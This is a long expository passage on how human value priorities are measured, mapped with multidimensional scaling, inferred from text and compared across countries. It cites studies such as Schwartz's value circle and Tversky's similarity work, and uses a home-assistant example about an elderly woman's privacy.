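A profile is useful to a machine only while it stays roughly accurate. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years and measured nine values seven times.

For each value, a rank correlation measured how consistently people kept their order, from highest score to lowest, between two surveys. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

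Most of the drop in correlation had already happened between 2008 and 2009, when the correlation was 0.53. If real change were the main cause, the correlations should have fallen more steadily over the years. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so much of the early drop is probably measurement error or passing moods. If nobody's real priorities changed in that first year, 0.53 is an estimate of the scores' reliability. Dividing the 12-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.53 then suggests that people's real priorities were fairly stable, correlating at about 0.83 over the period. However, the questionnaire would be less reliable than the earlier example assumed, which would raise the chance of a reversal in that example from 26% to 30%.

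Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 and the median was 0.70, but a quarter of people had a correlation below 0.47. Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, averaged 0.48 and baby boomers 0.64. In the oldest generation, the average importance of the values did not change. An assistant could therefore probably rely on an 84-year-old's profile for longer than on a 20-year-old's, though some older people also changed a great deal.

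People may also weigh values differently in different situations without changing their general outlook. In *Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?*, Howes and Gifford (2009) sent 276 community residents a questionnaire describing a realistic conflict of values over an environmental issue, and found that judgements of importance varied with the situation. The woman might generally put self-direction first but want more protection on the day she comes home from hospital.

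### How well scores predict behaviour

If value scores are valid, they should help predict what people do. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, tested this by comparing the values of 20,464 people with experts' ratings of the positions of the party each person chose. Values shared 8% of the variance with the party's position on cultural issues, such as civil liberties and national traditions, 4% with its position on economic issues, and 1% with how populist it was.

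A shared variance of 8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which is a clear pattern in a large population but of little use for predicting one person's vote. Knowing a voter's values would reduce the typical error in guessing the cultural position of their party by only about 4%.

Some values are more strongly linked to behaviour than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to matching everyday behaviour, while hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately linked. The links for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginal. They suggested that social norms might explain the difference. If nearly everyone locks their front door, we learn little from it about who values security most. The assistant may therefore learn more from the woman's habits about her self-direction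 than about her concern for safety.

How well a value predicts behaviour also depends on how important the value is to the person. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, noted that most research finds weak to moderate links between values and behaviour, but showed that the links are stronger among people who rate the value highly. This held even for behaviour that circumstances strongly limit, such as the share of spending that goes on clothes and shoes. The behaviour was self-reported, so people who like to appear consistent may have inflated some of the links. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern for behaviour one and two years later in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. They also found it when they compared tradition and universalism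 with donations to charity. For machine value learning, a person's top values should therefore be better predictors of their behaviour than the values in the middle of their profile.

Even an accurate score can correlate weakly with behaviour, partly because random error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them. Suppose the true correlation between valuing self-direction and refusing help is 0.5. If the value score has a reliability of 0.70 and a single refusal, which might depend on the weather or who is offering, has one of only 0.30, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.70 × 0.30), or about 0.23. Researchers can recover some of the lost correlation by adding up many acts.

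Behaviour also has many causes other than values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen list party loyalty, familiarity and even candidates' looks among the influences on voting. They found stronger links between values and voting among more educated voters and, for cultural issues, when the party emphasised those issues. People can vote according to their values only if they know what the parties stand for. Voting may also influence values. Someone who votes for a party because they like its leader's voice may come to share its concern for nature.

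Values also affect choices through the way a person sees the options. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people read about hypothetical situations and chose between two actions that expressed different values. Their values were related to their choices, but this relation disappeared when the researchers controlled for how attractive each person found the actions. The woman may value security highly and still keep quiet about the fall, either because she wants to spare her daughter worry or because she doubts that telling her would prevent another fall. Her silence alone is weak evidence that her security score is wrong.

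Someone could use these explanations to excuse almost any bad score, so they need to be tested. Knoppen and Saris found that a narrower score for concern for nature predicted green behaviour better than the broad score did. If other causes of behaviour were the only reason for the weak links, the narrower score should not have done better, so some of the weakness came from the way the questionnaire grouped its items.

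### Values read from text

Researchers can also try to infer people's values from what they write, without a questionnaire. A home assistant would have plenty of material, including the woman's messages to friends. But someone first has to decide which values a text expresses, and readers often disagree.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in posts from the social network X. They asked 1,079 Americans to read 30 posts each and rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly each post expressed each of the nineteen values. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw strong concern for others and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

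The average rank correlation between two readers of the same post was only 0.20, even though all the readers had completed training and passed a short test. Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure exaggerates the disagreement. Most ratings were 0, so small differences could change the order of many values at once. They also had to leave out cases in which both readers agreed perfectly by rating every value 0. The average reader differed from the consensus of the others by 1.1 points on the seven-point scale.

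Some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the nineteen values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. The eight included both kinds of security and both kinds of self-direction, so two people reading the woman's messages might disagree about whether they express the values that matter for the assistant's decision.

Epstein and colleagues then tested how well a language model could predict a reader's ratings:

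| Compared with one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that readers agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

To adjust the predictions, each reader answered 25 further questions about posts and values that had divided an earlier group. The final correlation was 0.13 (66%) higher than the one between two readers. Most of this gain came from learning the general consensus, and adjusting to the individual added only 0.04. The test posts were new, but the models had already learned from the same people's ratings of other posts, so the gain might be smaller for a new user.

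Experts also disagree about values in text. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) had 66 researchers who study values annotate news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. The finished dataset contains 2,648 texts and 74,231 sentences. The annotators trained with flashcards and met regularly to discuss hard cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.49 for the nineteen values and 0.55 for the original ten, below a common minimum standard of 0.667. Agreement on the nineteen values ranged from 0.34 in German to 0.68 in Greek.

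The two studies measured different things, so these figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.20 for social media posts. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared labels only where two annotators had marked largely the same words, so both had already decided that the passage expressed some value. Even then, two experts gave different but reasonable labels to a passage about getting qualified bus drivers so that children reach school safely. One labelled it as concern for other people, and the other as societal security.

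Both teams think some disagreement reflects differences in interpretation that more training would not remove, but they handle it differently. Scharfbillig and colleagues had senior experts settle the disputes, which gives researchers consistent labels for comparing parties and countries. A machine trained on those labels would learn the experts' reading of a text. Epstein and colleagues predict how each reader would interpret a text, which is closer to what the home assistant needs. If the woman writes to a friend that she doesn't want any fuss, the assistant has to work out what she means, and the label most experts would choose may be wrong for her.

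Even correct labels would not amount to a value profile, because people can write about a value often without giving it high priority. In the political texts, societal security was the most common value, and security was the only value that annotators marked as under threat more often than as achieved. Journalists who cover wars and crime write about security constantly, whatever their own priorities. Similarly, the woman might write about her safety every day for a month after a fall because her friends keep asking about it.

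## How do similarity data become a map of values?

Schwartz's value circle is a claim about which values belong together. Researchers have tested it with two kinds of data, both called similarity.

### Two meanings of similarity

Two values can be similar because the same people find them important. If respondents who score security highly also tend to score conformity highly, the scores correlate, even though nobody has considered whether the two values are alike. People can also compare two values directly and judge them similar in meaning.

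Two values that a person associates with each other can still conflict. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, give the example of someone who associates wealth with helpfulness because doctors earn money by saving lives. That person may still recognise that the two values conflict when a beggar asks for money.

Two values can be correlated even when people find one more important than the other. Suppose three people rate power 1, 2 and 3, respectively, and achievement 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is perfect, yet all three people rate achievement three points higher than power. From this correlation, a machine could infer that someone who rates power higher than most people do will also rate achievement higher than most people do, but not that she gives the two values the same priority.

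In *Basic human values*, Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) raised the possibility that word meanings produce the value circle. A respondent who has just rated "obedient" low might also rate "politeness" low because the words are related, without thinking again about what she wants. In one experiment, 48 psychology students rated the importance of values presented in pairs, then rated how related in meaning the two values were. The more related they judged two values to be, the closer their importance ratings were. But the correlation between relatedness and the gap in importance ratings was only −0.26, so relatedness accounted for about 7% of the variance.

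Distance on the value circle predicted the gap even less well, with correlations of 0.07 in this experiment and 0.14 in an earlier one with 44 students. The correlations are weak partly because each rating was a single answer on a four-point scale. Still, the home assistant could infer little about how the 84-year-old woman would rate one value if it knew only how she rated a related one.

These experiments were mainly designed to measure speed. After rating one value, students rated another faster if the two were close together or opposite on the circle than if they were unrelated. This pattern remained after Pakizeh and colleagues controlled for how related in meaning the students thought the values were. When 52 other students chose the more important of two values, they took longest over values that were close together, as expected if people find such values about equally important. So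 meaning doesn't fully explain the circle, at least for students at one university and about twenty hand-picked pairs.

### From dissimilarities to a map

Either kind of data can fill a table with one number for each pair of items. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns this table into a map on which the distances between items match the numbers as closely as possible.

MDS programs usually need dissimilarities, so researchers first have to convert correlations. *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R* (Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, 2022) lists √(1 − *r*) as one formula for this, where *r* is the correlation between two values. A correlation of 1 becomes a dissimilarity of 0, a correlation of 0 becomes 1, and a correlation of −1 becomes √2, or about 1.41.

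In an idealised version of Schwartz's four higher-order groups, neighbours are unrelated and opposites have a correlation of −1. Openness to change then has a dissimilarity of 1 from its neighbours, self-enhancement and self-transcendence, and 1.41 from its opposite, conservation. Classical scaling, the oldest form of the method, finds the map directly. *An Introduction to MDS* (Wickelmaier, 2003) sets out the steps.

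The program begins by squaring the dissimilarities. Each row of the table now contains 0 (the item with itself), 1, 2 and 1, so every row and column has a mean of 1, and so does the whole table. Next comes double-centring. From each entry, the program subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds the mean of the whole table, and multiplies the result by −½. For neighbours, this gives −½ × (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0. The full table is:

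| | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Self-enhancement | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Conservation | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-transcendence | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

These numbers describe positions relative to the centre of the map. A negative entry means two items lie in opposite directions from the centre, and a zero means they lie at right angles.

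The program then extracts the table's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives the items' relative positions along one axis, and its eigenvalue measures how far the items spread out along that axis. Here the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so two axes are enough and the map is flat. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates:

- openness to change (0.71, 0)
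- self-enhancement (0, 0.71)
- conservation (−0.71, 0)
- self-transcendence (0, −0.71)

The four items form a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41, which reproduces every dissimilarity exactly.

Because the two eigenvalues are equal, axes rotated by any angle, such as 45 degrees, would fit just as well. Distances alone never determine a map's orientation. Wickelmaier applied the same steps to the distances between Copenhagen, Aarhus, Odense and Aalborg and recovered the right arrangement of cities, but the axes did not run north–south and east–west.

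### Ordinal scaling and stress

Real data rarely fit a flat map exactly. If opposite groups had a correlation of −0.5 instead of −1, their dissimilarity would be 1.22, and no flat map could place all the neighbours 1 apart and both pairs of opposites 1.22 apart. The program can then only approximate the dissimilarities, and stress measures how far the distances on the map are from them.

Classical scaling also treats the dissimilarities as if someone had measured them with a ruler. This is too strict for human judgements, because a person who rates one pair of values 80 out of 100 for similarity and another pair 40 probably doesn't mean that the first pair is exactly twice as similar. Ordinal MDS uses only the order of the dissimilarities. The program may stretch or compress them in any way that keeps them in order, and then looks for points whose distances match the adjusted numbers. The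 usual formula is

stress = √( Σ(*f*(*p*) − *d*)² / Σ*d*² )

where *p* is the dissimilarity of a pair, *f*(*p*) is its adjusted value, *d* is the distance between the two points on the map, and the sums run over all pairs. The program starts from some arrangement of the points and finds the best adjustment for it. It then moves the points to reduce the stress, and repeats both steps until the stress is low enough.

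In the example, a square with sides of 0.93 and diagonals of 1.32 comes close to the unadjusted dissimilarities of 1 and 1.22, with a stress of about 0.07. Ordinal MDS can reach a stress of 0 with any square, because it only requires opposites to lie further apart than neighbours, but the map then no longer shows how strongly the opposites conflict. When Mair and colleagues mapped correlations between eight items in an intelligence test, the stress was 0.227 if distances had to be proportional to the dissimilarities and 0.015 if only their order counted.

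By an old rule of thumb, a stress of 0.20 is poor, 0.10 is fair and 0.05 is good. Mair and colleagues object to applying this rule mechanically, partly because stress rises with the number of items. Some researchers instead check whether their stress is lower than random numbers would produce, but real data nearly always have some structure, so they nearly always pass. A program can also stop at an arrangement that no small change improves, even though a quite different one would fit better. Mair and colleagues therefore recommend running the program from many starting points and comparing the maps.

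### How correlations produce the value circle

Schwartz's circle comes from correlations between importance ratings. A researcher asks a large group to rate the 57 values in the Schwartz Value Survey, calculates the correlation between every pair across respondents (1,596 correlations), and gives the results to an MDS program. Values that correlate positively tend to end up close together on the map, and those with weak or negative correlations far apart. The researcher then checks whether lines across the map can separate the ten basic values into wedges in the expected order.

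Centring the ratings pushes correlations downwards, but this has a limited effect on an ordinal map because the map depends only on the order of the correlations. If centring lowered every correlation by the same amount, the map would stay the same.

According to Pakizeh and colleagues, analyses of this kind have supported the model in more than 200 samples from 60 countries, though critics doubt how well the usual technique can detect a circle. They also report that 44 of the 56 values in Schwartz's data fell consistently in the expected region across cultures.

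Mair and colleagues tested the shape more directly. They used unfolding, a relative of MDS that places people and values on one map so that people lie near the values they rate highly. With survey answers from 327 people, the stress was 0.171 when the ten values could lie anywhere and 0.179 when they had to lie on a circle, so the circle barely worsened the fit. With portrait answers from 151 people, the stress rose from 0.208 to 0.274 when the researchers fixed the values at equal steps around a circle. The two analyses used different data and settings, but together they suggest that the values form a rough ring with uneven gaps. A machine that measured how alike two values are by counting steps around the circle would therefore make errors.

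The circle also describes differences between people, and a particular group may not fit it. Coelho and colleagues point out that general practitioners presumably need both achievement and benevolence to succeed, although the model places these values on opposite sides of the circle. The two might appear next to each other in a sample of doctors.

### Comparing two maps

Because MDS does not fix a map's orientation, two maps can look different even when they contain the same information. A Procrustes comparison removes these differences by lining up the maps' centres, then rotating, rescaling and, if necessary, flipping one map until matching points lie as close together as possible. The remaining gaps are real differences in arrangement.

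Coelho and colleagues report the fit between two maps as a number similar to a correlation, where 1 means the maps coincide. The square of this number is the share of the variation in the points' positions that the two maps have in common. A fit of 0.86 therefore means they share about 74% of the variation, and a fit of 0.49 means they share about 24%.

This comparison tests whether the values on the map are where Schwartz's model places them, which stress does not measure. A flat map can have low stress, meaning that it represents the data well, and still place the values in completely different positions.

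### Maps drawn from meaning

Coelho and colleagues tested whether people's judgements of meaning produce the same circle as their importance ratings. They ran seven studies with 1,086 people in nine samples, seven from the UK and two from Brazil.

| Study | Task | People | Stress | Fit to Schwartz's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rate the similarity of 16 specific values, in 120 pairs | 109 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
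| 2 | Rate the similarity of the ten basic values, in 45 pairs | 111 (UK), 69 (Brazil) | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.89, 0.92 |
| 3 | Rate how similar each of 57 values is to the ten basic values | 156 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Rate how similar each of 57 values is to the four higher-order groups | 107 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 5 | Place each of 57 values on the model's two dimensions | 167 (UK), 86 (Brazil) | No MDS | 0.73, 0.72 |
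| 6 | Sort 57 values into piles | 129 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 7 | Arrange 57 values on a screen | 152 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

All the fits were statistically significant, but a fit can be better than chance and still be poor.

In the first study, values from opposing groups appeared on opposite sides of the map, but some neighbours swapped places, such as pleasure with independence and self-respect, and the security values with tradition and conformity. In the second study, security was next to power. In the third, 54 of the 57 values were roughly where the model predicts, and the exceptions were "healthy", "privacy" and "responsible".

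The fifth study produced more exceptions. British participants placed eight values on the wrong side of a dimension, six from self-transcendence: inner harmony, meaning in life, mature love, a spiritual life, wisdom and true friendship. Brazilian participants misplaced nine values, including politeness, humility and health. Coelho and colleagues concluded that this study did not clearly support the oppositions between the higher-order groups. They suggest that the misplaced values are broad enough to serve several motives. For example, people can use wisdom to help others or to advance their own careers.

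Privacy is the most troublesome value for the home assistant, because the woman is asking it to keep something private. The model groups privacy with openness to change, but in the fifth study participants in both countries put it on the conservation side, though the British average was close to the middle. It was also one of the two values that fitted the map worst in the third study. If the assistant took privacy's position from the theory, it would be relying on one of the least settled points on the map.

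Pile sorting gave the weakest match. Participants sorted the values into as many piles as they liked, and Coelho and colleagues counted how often each pair of values ended up in different piles. The resulting map had essentially one dimension. Self-transcendence and conservation values, which concern how a person relates to others, were mixed together at one end, and the more personal values of self-enhancement and openness to change at the other. The method may partly explain this result, because some people make only a few large piles, and someone who makes two piles can record only whether two values are together or apart.

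In the seventh study, participants dragged all 57 values around a screen so that similar values were close together, and also rated how important each value was to them. Coelho and colleagues compared a map of meaning, based on the placements, with a map of importance, based on the ratings. The fit between the two was 0.74. They drew the importance map using restrictions from an earlier test of Schwartz's structure, which may have biased it towards his model.

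This looks like a much stronger link than the correlation of −0.26 that Pakizeh and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different things. Pakizeh and colleagues tried to predict the gap between one person's ratings of two values. Coelho and colleagues compared maps that combined the answers of 152 people, so individual quirks and random errors largely cancelled out. A machine could learn from such maps how people in general relate values to one another and still make poor predictions about an individual.

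The individual maps from the same study support this caution. The maps of 90 of the 152 participants (59%) matched Schwartz's model better than chance. More educated participants' maps matched it more closely (a correlation of 0.28), either because these participants draw finer distinctions between values or because they understood the words better.

### How much the match proves

The high fits come mostly from studies that gave participants part of the theory. Participants in the second study saw short definitions of Schwartz's ten basic values, and those in the third and fourth compared specific values with his categories. Participants in the fifth study first read a summary of the theory. Only the first, sixth and seventh studies asked people to compare specific values with one another, without the categories. The first used 16 values that Coelho and colleagues had chosen to be well spaced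 around the model. With all 57 values, the fits fell to 0.49 and 0.71. The seventh study's design also made a two-dimensional result more likely, because people had to arrange the values on a flat screen.

The target coordinates were approximate too. Coelho and colleagues estimated them by eye from Schwartz's published map and used one point for each higher-order group, so all four self-enhancement values in the first study, for instance, had the same target. This made a perfect fit impossible, and the scores look somewhat worse than they should. The comparison also could not penalise a value for being in the wrong place within its group, so the score did not properly reflect security changing places with tradition and conformity.

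Three of the nine samples consisted entirely of psychology students, and one mixed students with members of the public. The three student samples made up 40% of participants, and about nine in ten of these students were women. But the two highest fits came from the mixed British sample and members of the public in Brazil, so the use of students doesn't explain the match.

On balance, the studies give good evidence that people tend to see the four broad groups as Schwartz arranged them. The evidence for the exact position of any single value is much weaker, and Coelho and colleagues say they would need larger samples to tell whether particular deviations are reliable.

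### What a map leaves out

A map of values doesn't show priorities, even along its axes. In the worked example, the program could have rotated the axes freely. When one axis accounts for more of the spread than another, this only means that the items differ more along it. A researcher also has to decide what each axis represents. Wickelmaier shows a map of correlations between crime rates in American states, on which a person might interpret one axis as running from crimes against people to crimes against property.

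The map also gives each pair of values one fixed distance in every situation, even though some actions, such as installing the alarm that only the woman controls, serve two opposing values at once. *Mental representations of values and behaviors* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2021) extended the similarity method to everyday behaviours and found that one behaviour often expresses several values. Whether two values conflict therefore depends on which actions are available, which a map of values alone doesn't show. *Respects for Similarity* quotes an earlier argument by Murphy and Medin that two things have no single degree of similarity, because the features people attend to vary with the context and the task. In the seven studies, sorting values into piles and rating them in pairs produced noticeably different maps, which fits this argument.

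A more basic objection is that human similarity judgements may not behave like distances. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) listed three rules that every distance obeys. A thing's distance from itself is zero, the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*, and going from *a* to *c* directly is never longer than going through *b*.

He used an example about countries to question the last rule. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Values with several meanings could cause the same problem. Health resembles pleasure in one respect and safety in another, but a map that places health close to both must also place pleasure fairly close to safety. Coelho and colleagues note that "healthy" has appeared in several regions in earlier research.

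Tversky tested the second rule, symmetry, in experiments with Israeli students. He made 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. He then asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with each pair in the opposite order for the second group. On average, students gave higher ratings when they compared the less prominent country with the more prominent one. In a different test, 32 people saw two letters in quick succession and had to decide whether they were the same. They mistook a letter for one that contained it, such as F for E, 17.1% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4% of the time.

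To explain these results, Tversky treated each item as a collection of features:

similarity of *a* to *b* = *θ* × (shared features) − *α* × (features only *a* has) − *β* × (features only *b* has)

The Greek letters are weights, and a set of features counts for more when its features are more noticeable. People focus on the item they are asked about, *a*, so *α* is larger than *β*. Suppose the features that privacy and freedom share total 4, the features only privacy has total 1, and the features only freedom has total 5, because freedom is the broader idea. If the shared features have a weight of 1, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.2, the similarity of privacy to freedom is 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. The similarity of freedom to privacy is 4 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

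An ordinary map has room for only one distance between privacy and freedom, so it cannot represent both numbers. Coelho and colleagues' first study presented each pair only once, with its two values in alphabetical order, so its results cannot show how asymmetric judgements about values are. Tversky himself thought that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

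Researchers who collect judgements in both directions can keep the extra information with a method described by Mair and colleagues, which splits each pair of judgements into an average and a difference. In the example, the average is 1.9 and each judgement differs from it by 0.6. The program draws the map from the averages and adds arrows to show the direction of the differences. For a learning machine, it may be simpler to skip the map and store both numbers.

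## How much do value priorities and their meaning vary between people and cultures?

Suppose the company that makes the home assistant sells it in thirty countries and knows only which country each new customer lives in. The assistant could start from the average value profile of that country. How useful this is depends on how much countries differ from one another compared with how much people differ within each country.

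### Differences between and within countries

The variance between countries reflects how far apart the national averages are, and the variance within countries reflects how far individuals are from their own country's average. Researchers summarise the two in the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation that lies between countries:

share between countries = variance between / (variance between + variance within)

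If the share is 0, every country has the same average. If it is 1, everyone in a country gives the same answer.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values. They used three datasets that measured values in different ways: the Schwartz Value Survey (41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries), the Portrait Values Questionnaire (42,359 people in 19 European countries) and the World Values Survey (84,887 people in 62 countries). Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important almost everywhere. Only conformity showed the pattern expected of a value that people share within a culture but not across cultures.

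More recently, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, analysed answers to 243 questions from 147,260 people in 88 countries. Their main figures come from a subset of 59 countries in which Western countries are less overrepresented. Country accounted for about 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% each for corruption and migration, and 9% for science and technology. It accounted for less than 10% for the qualities that people want children to have, which is probably the topic closest to basic values. Country did not account for more than 50% of the variance on any question. Religion also stands out in Fischer and Schwartz's data, for which Palikot and colleagues cite a share of about 25% for the item "devout".

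Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variance in security scores. Take one country that is a standard deviation above the average country and another that is a standard deviation below. If we pick one person at random from each, the person from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries were identical. Knowing a person's country would reduce the typical error in guessing their score by about 5%. If country accounted for 26% of the variance, as it does for religion, the 68% would rise to about 80% and the 5% to about 14%.

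The shares probably understate the differences between countries somewhat, because random error in people's answers counts as variation within countries. If a score has a reliability of 0.60, a measured share of 10% corresponds to about 17% of the real variation. Even so, most of the variation is between people in the same country. The 84-year-old woman and her daughter live in the same country, so the assistant cannot learn from that country's average profile why they disagree about reporting the fall.

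### The case for national averages

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel see a larger role for countries. They place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. They argued that the differences between countries on this map are much larger than the differences within them.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. The map uses answers about God, abortion and homosexuality, among other topics, and Palikot and colleagues found the largest differences between countries in these areas. Combining several answers into one score also raises the share of variation that lies between countries, because some of the variation between individuals averages out. Clear separation between countries on such a map therefore doesn't show that they differ as much on security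 or self-direction.

Schwartz has also defended the study of national cultures. In *Causes of Culture* (2009), he treats a country's average scores as a measure of its cultural ideals. One of these ideals is embeddedness, which means finding meaning in life through one's group and its shared goals. Schwartz measured it by averaging the importance people gave to 15 items, including obedience, national security and respect for tradition. Egypt and Yemen scored especially high, and Switzerland and Austria especially low. Across at least 72 countries, those with higher embeddedness tended to have higher birth rates, larger families, less democracy and less equality for women, with each correlation stronger than 0.50.

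National averages are also stable. Schwartz cites a study of 38 countries in which scores on the map's two axes correlated at 0.91 and 0.94 over about nine years. In his own data from 21 countries, embeddedness scores correlated at 0.90 over about seven years. Individuals' scores in the Dutch study described earlier correlated at only about 0.5 from one survey to the next.

National averages can be stable even when people within each country differ widely. With 1,000 respondents per country, the two averages in the security example would be 0.63 points apart, each with a random error of about 0.03. Researchers could therefore rank the countries correctly every time, even though a random person from the lower-scoring country would outscore one from the higher-scoring country almost a third of the time. The averages may be enough for a government or historian, but not for an assistant serving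 one person.

National averages can also hide divisions within a country. If half the population puts self-direction far above security and the other half does the opposite, the average shows no preference, just as it would if everyone valued the two equally. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object that national averages describe a fictitious middle person, and propose counting types of people instead. The value circle implies ten ideal rankings, one for each value. For example, someone who puts stimulation first should put hedonism and self-direction next, and tradition, conformity and security last. Witte and colleagues assign each person to the ideal ranking that best matches their own, or to an eleventh, unclassified group if no correlation reaches 0.50. They describe a country by how common each type is.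 Such a list would be a better starting point for a machine than an average, because it contains several realistic profiles and the probability that a person fits each one.

The way values group together also changes somewhat when researchers analyse country averages instead of individuals' answers. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, mapped values separately from differences between individuals and differences between countries, then compared the maps using a Procrustes analysis. The maps were substantially similar but fell somewhat short of a full match, partly because there were few countries and partly because some items changed position. Schwartz's country-level measure of embeddedness also groups some items differently, placing "forgiving" and "wisdom" with obedience and national security, whereas his theory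 of individual values places the first two in self-transcendence. Even if countries that score high on obedience also score high on forgiveness, a machine shouldn't infer that an obedient person is forgiving.

### When the same answer means different things

To compare average scores, researchers have to assume that survey questions work the same way in every country. This condition is called measurement invariance. Psychologists test it with a model of how a person answers a single question:

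answer = intercept + loading × true value + error

The true value is how much the person actually cares about something, such as personal security, on a scale where 0 is average. The intercept is the typical answer of someone whose true value is 0, and the loading is how much the answer rises when the true value rises by one. The error is random, so it averages out in a large group.

Suppose people in two countries care equally about security, so the average true value is 0 in both. In the first country, translators describe "secure surroundings" with an everyday word, and the intercept is 4.5 on the six-point scale. In the second, they use a word that suggests guards and fences, and the intercept is 4.0. The first country's average score will be half a point higher, even though its people don't value security more. Interviewing another 100,000 people would make the estimate of this false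 difference more precise but wouldn't remove it.

Loadings can differ too. If the loading is 1 in one country and 0.5 in another, people from the two countries who are equally far above average in their concern for security will give different answers, even if the intercepts are the same. Concern for security will also seem to affect behaviour differently in the two countries, because a one-point difference in answers reflects a larger difference in concern where the loading is 0.5.

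Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which value | Which values people distinguish |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to other things, such as age or behaviour |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

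To test for them, researchers fit the model to all the groups at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally force the intercepts to be equal as well. If a step makes the fit much worse, the questionnaire fails at that level.

### Tests in 49 groups and in eight countries

Schwartz and Cieciuch ran these tests on answers to the 57-item portrait questionnaire from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. They measured fit with an index on which 1 is perfect, and a drop of more than about 0.01 from one level to the next counts against invariance. They tested each higher-order group of values separately:

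| Values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Forcing equal loadings across the 49 groups barely worsened the fit for the first three groups of values, but forcing equal intercepts worsened it a great deal for all four. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore warn against comparing average scores across all 49 groups, but add that smaller sets of countries might pass the test of equal intercepts.

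Self-enhancement had further problems. By another measure of fit, its model failed even at the configural level until the researchers adjusted it. People clearly distinguished achievement from the two kinds of power in only about half the groups. The fit was worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel, and it tended to be better in more developed societies. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where people face scarcity.

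Even small differences in intercepts could matter, because the groups' averages are close together. For personal security, the middle half of the 49 groups had centred averages between 0.22 and 0.37, a range of only 0.15 points. Three questions measure this value, and if a translation raised answers to one of them by half a point, the group's score would rise by about 0.16, enough to move it from the bottom of that range to the top.

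Schwartz and Cieciuch consider metric invariance sufficient for comparing how different groups rank their values. This is safe when two values are far apart. In the typical group, caring for people close to oneself scored about 2.2 points higher than power over others, and no plausible translation error would reverse that. But under the model, a shifted intercept can reverse the order of two close values. The two values in the woman's kitchen example are fairly close, with freedom to determine one's own actions averaging 0.60 in the typical group and personal security 0.28.

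Personal security is also one of the four values that the questionnaire measured less reliably, with a reliability above 0.60 in only 16 of the 49 groups. In most groups, the assistant would therefore have to be cautious about an individual's security score, even without comparing it with scores from abroad.

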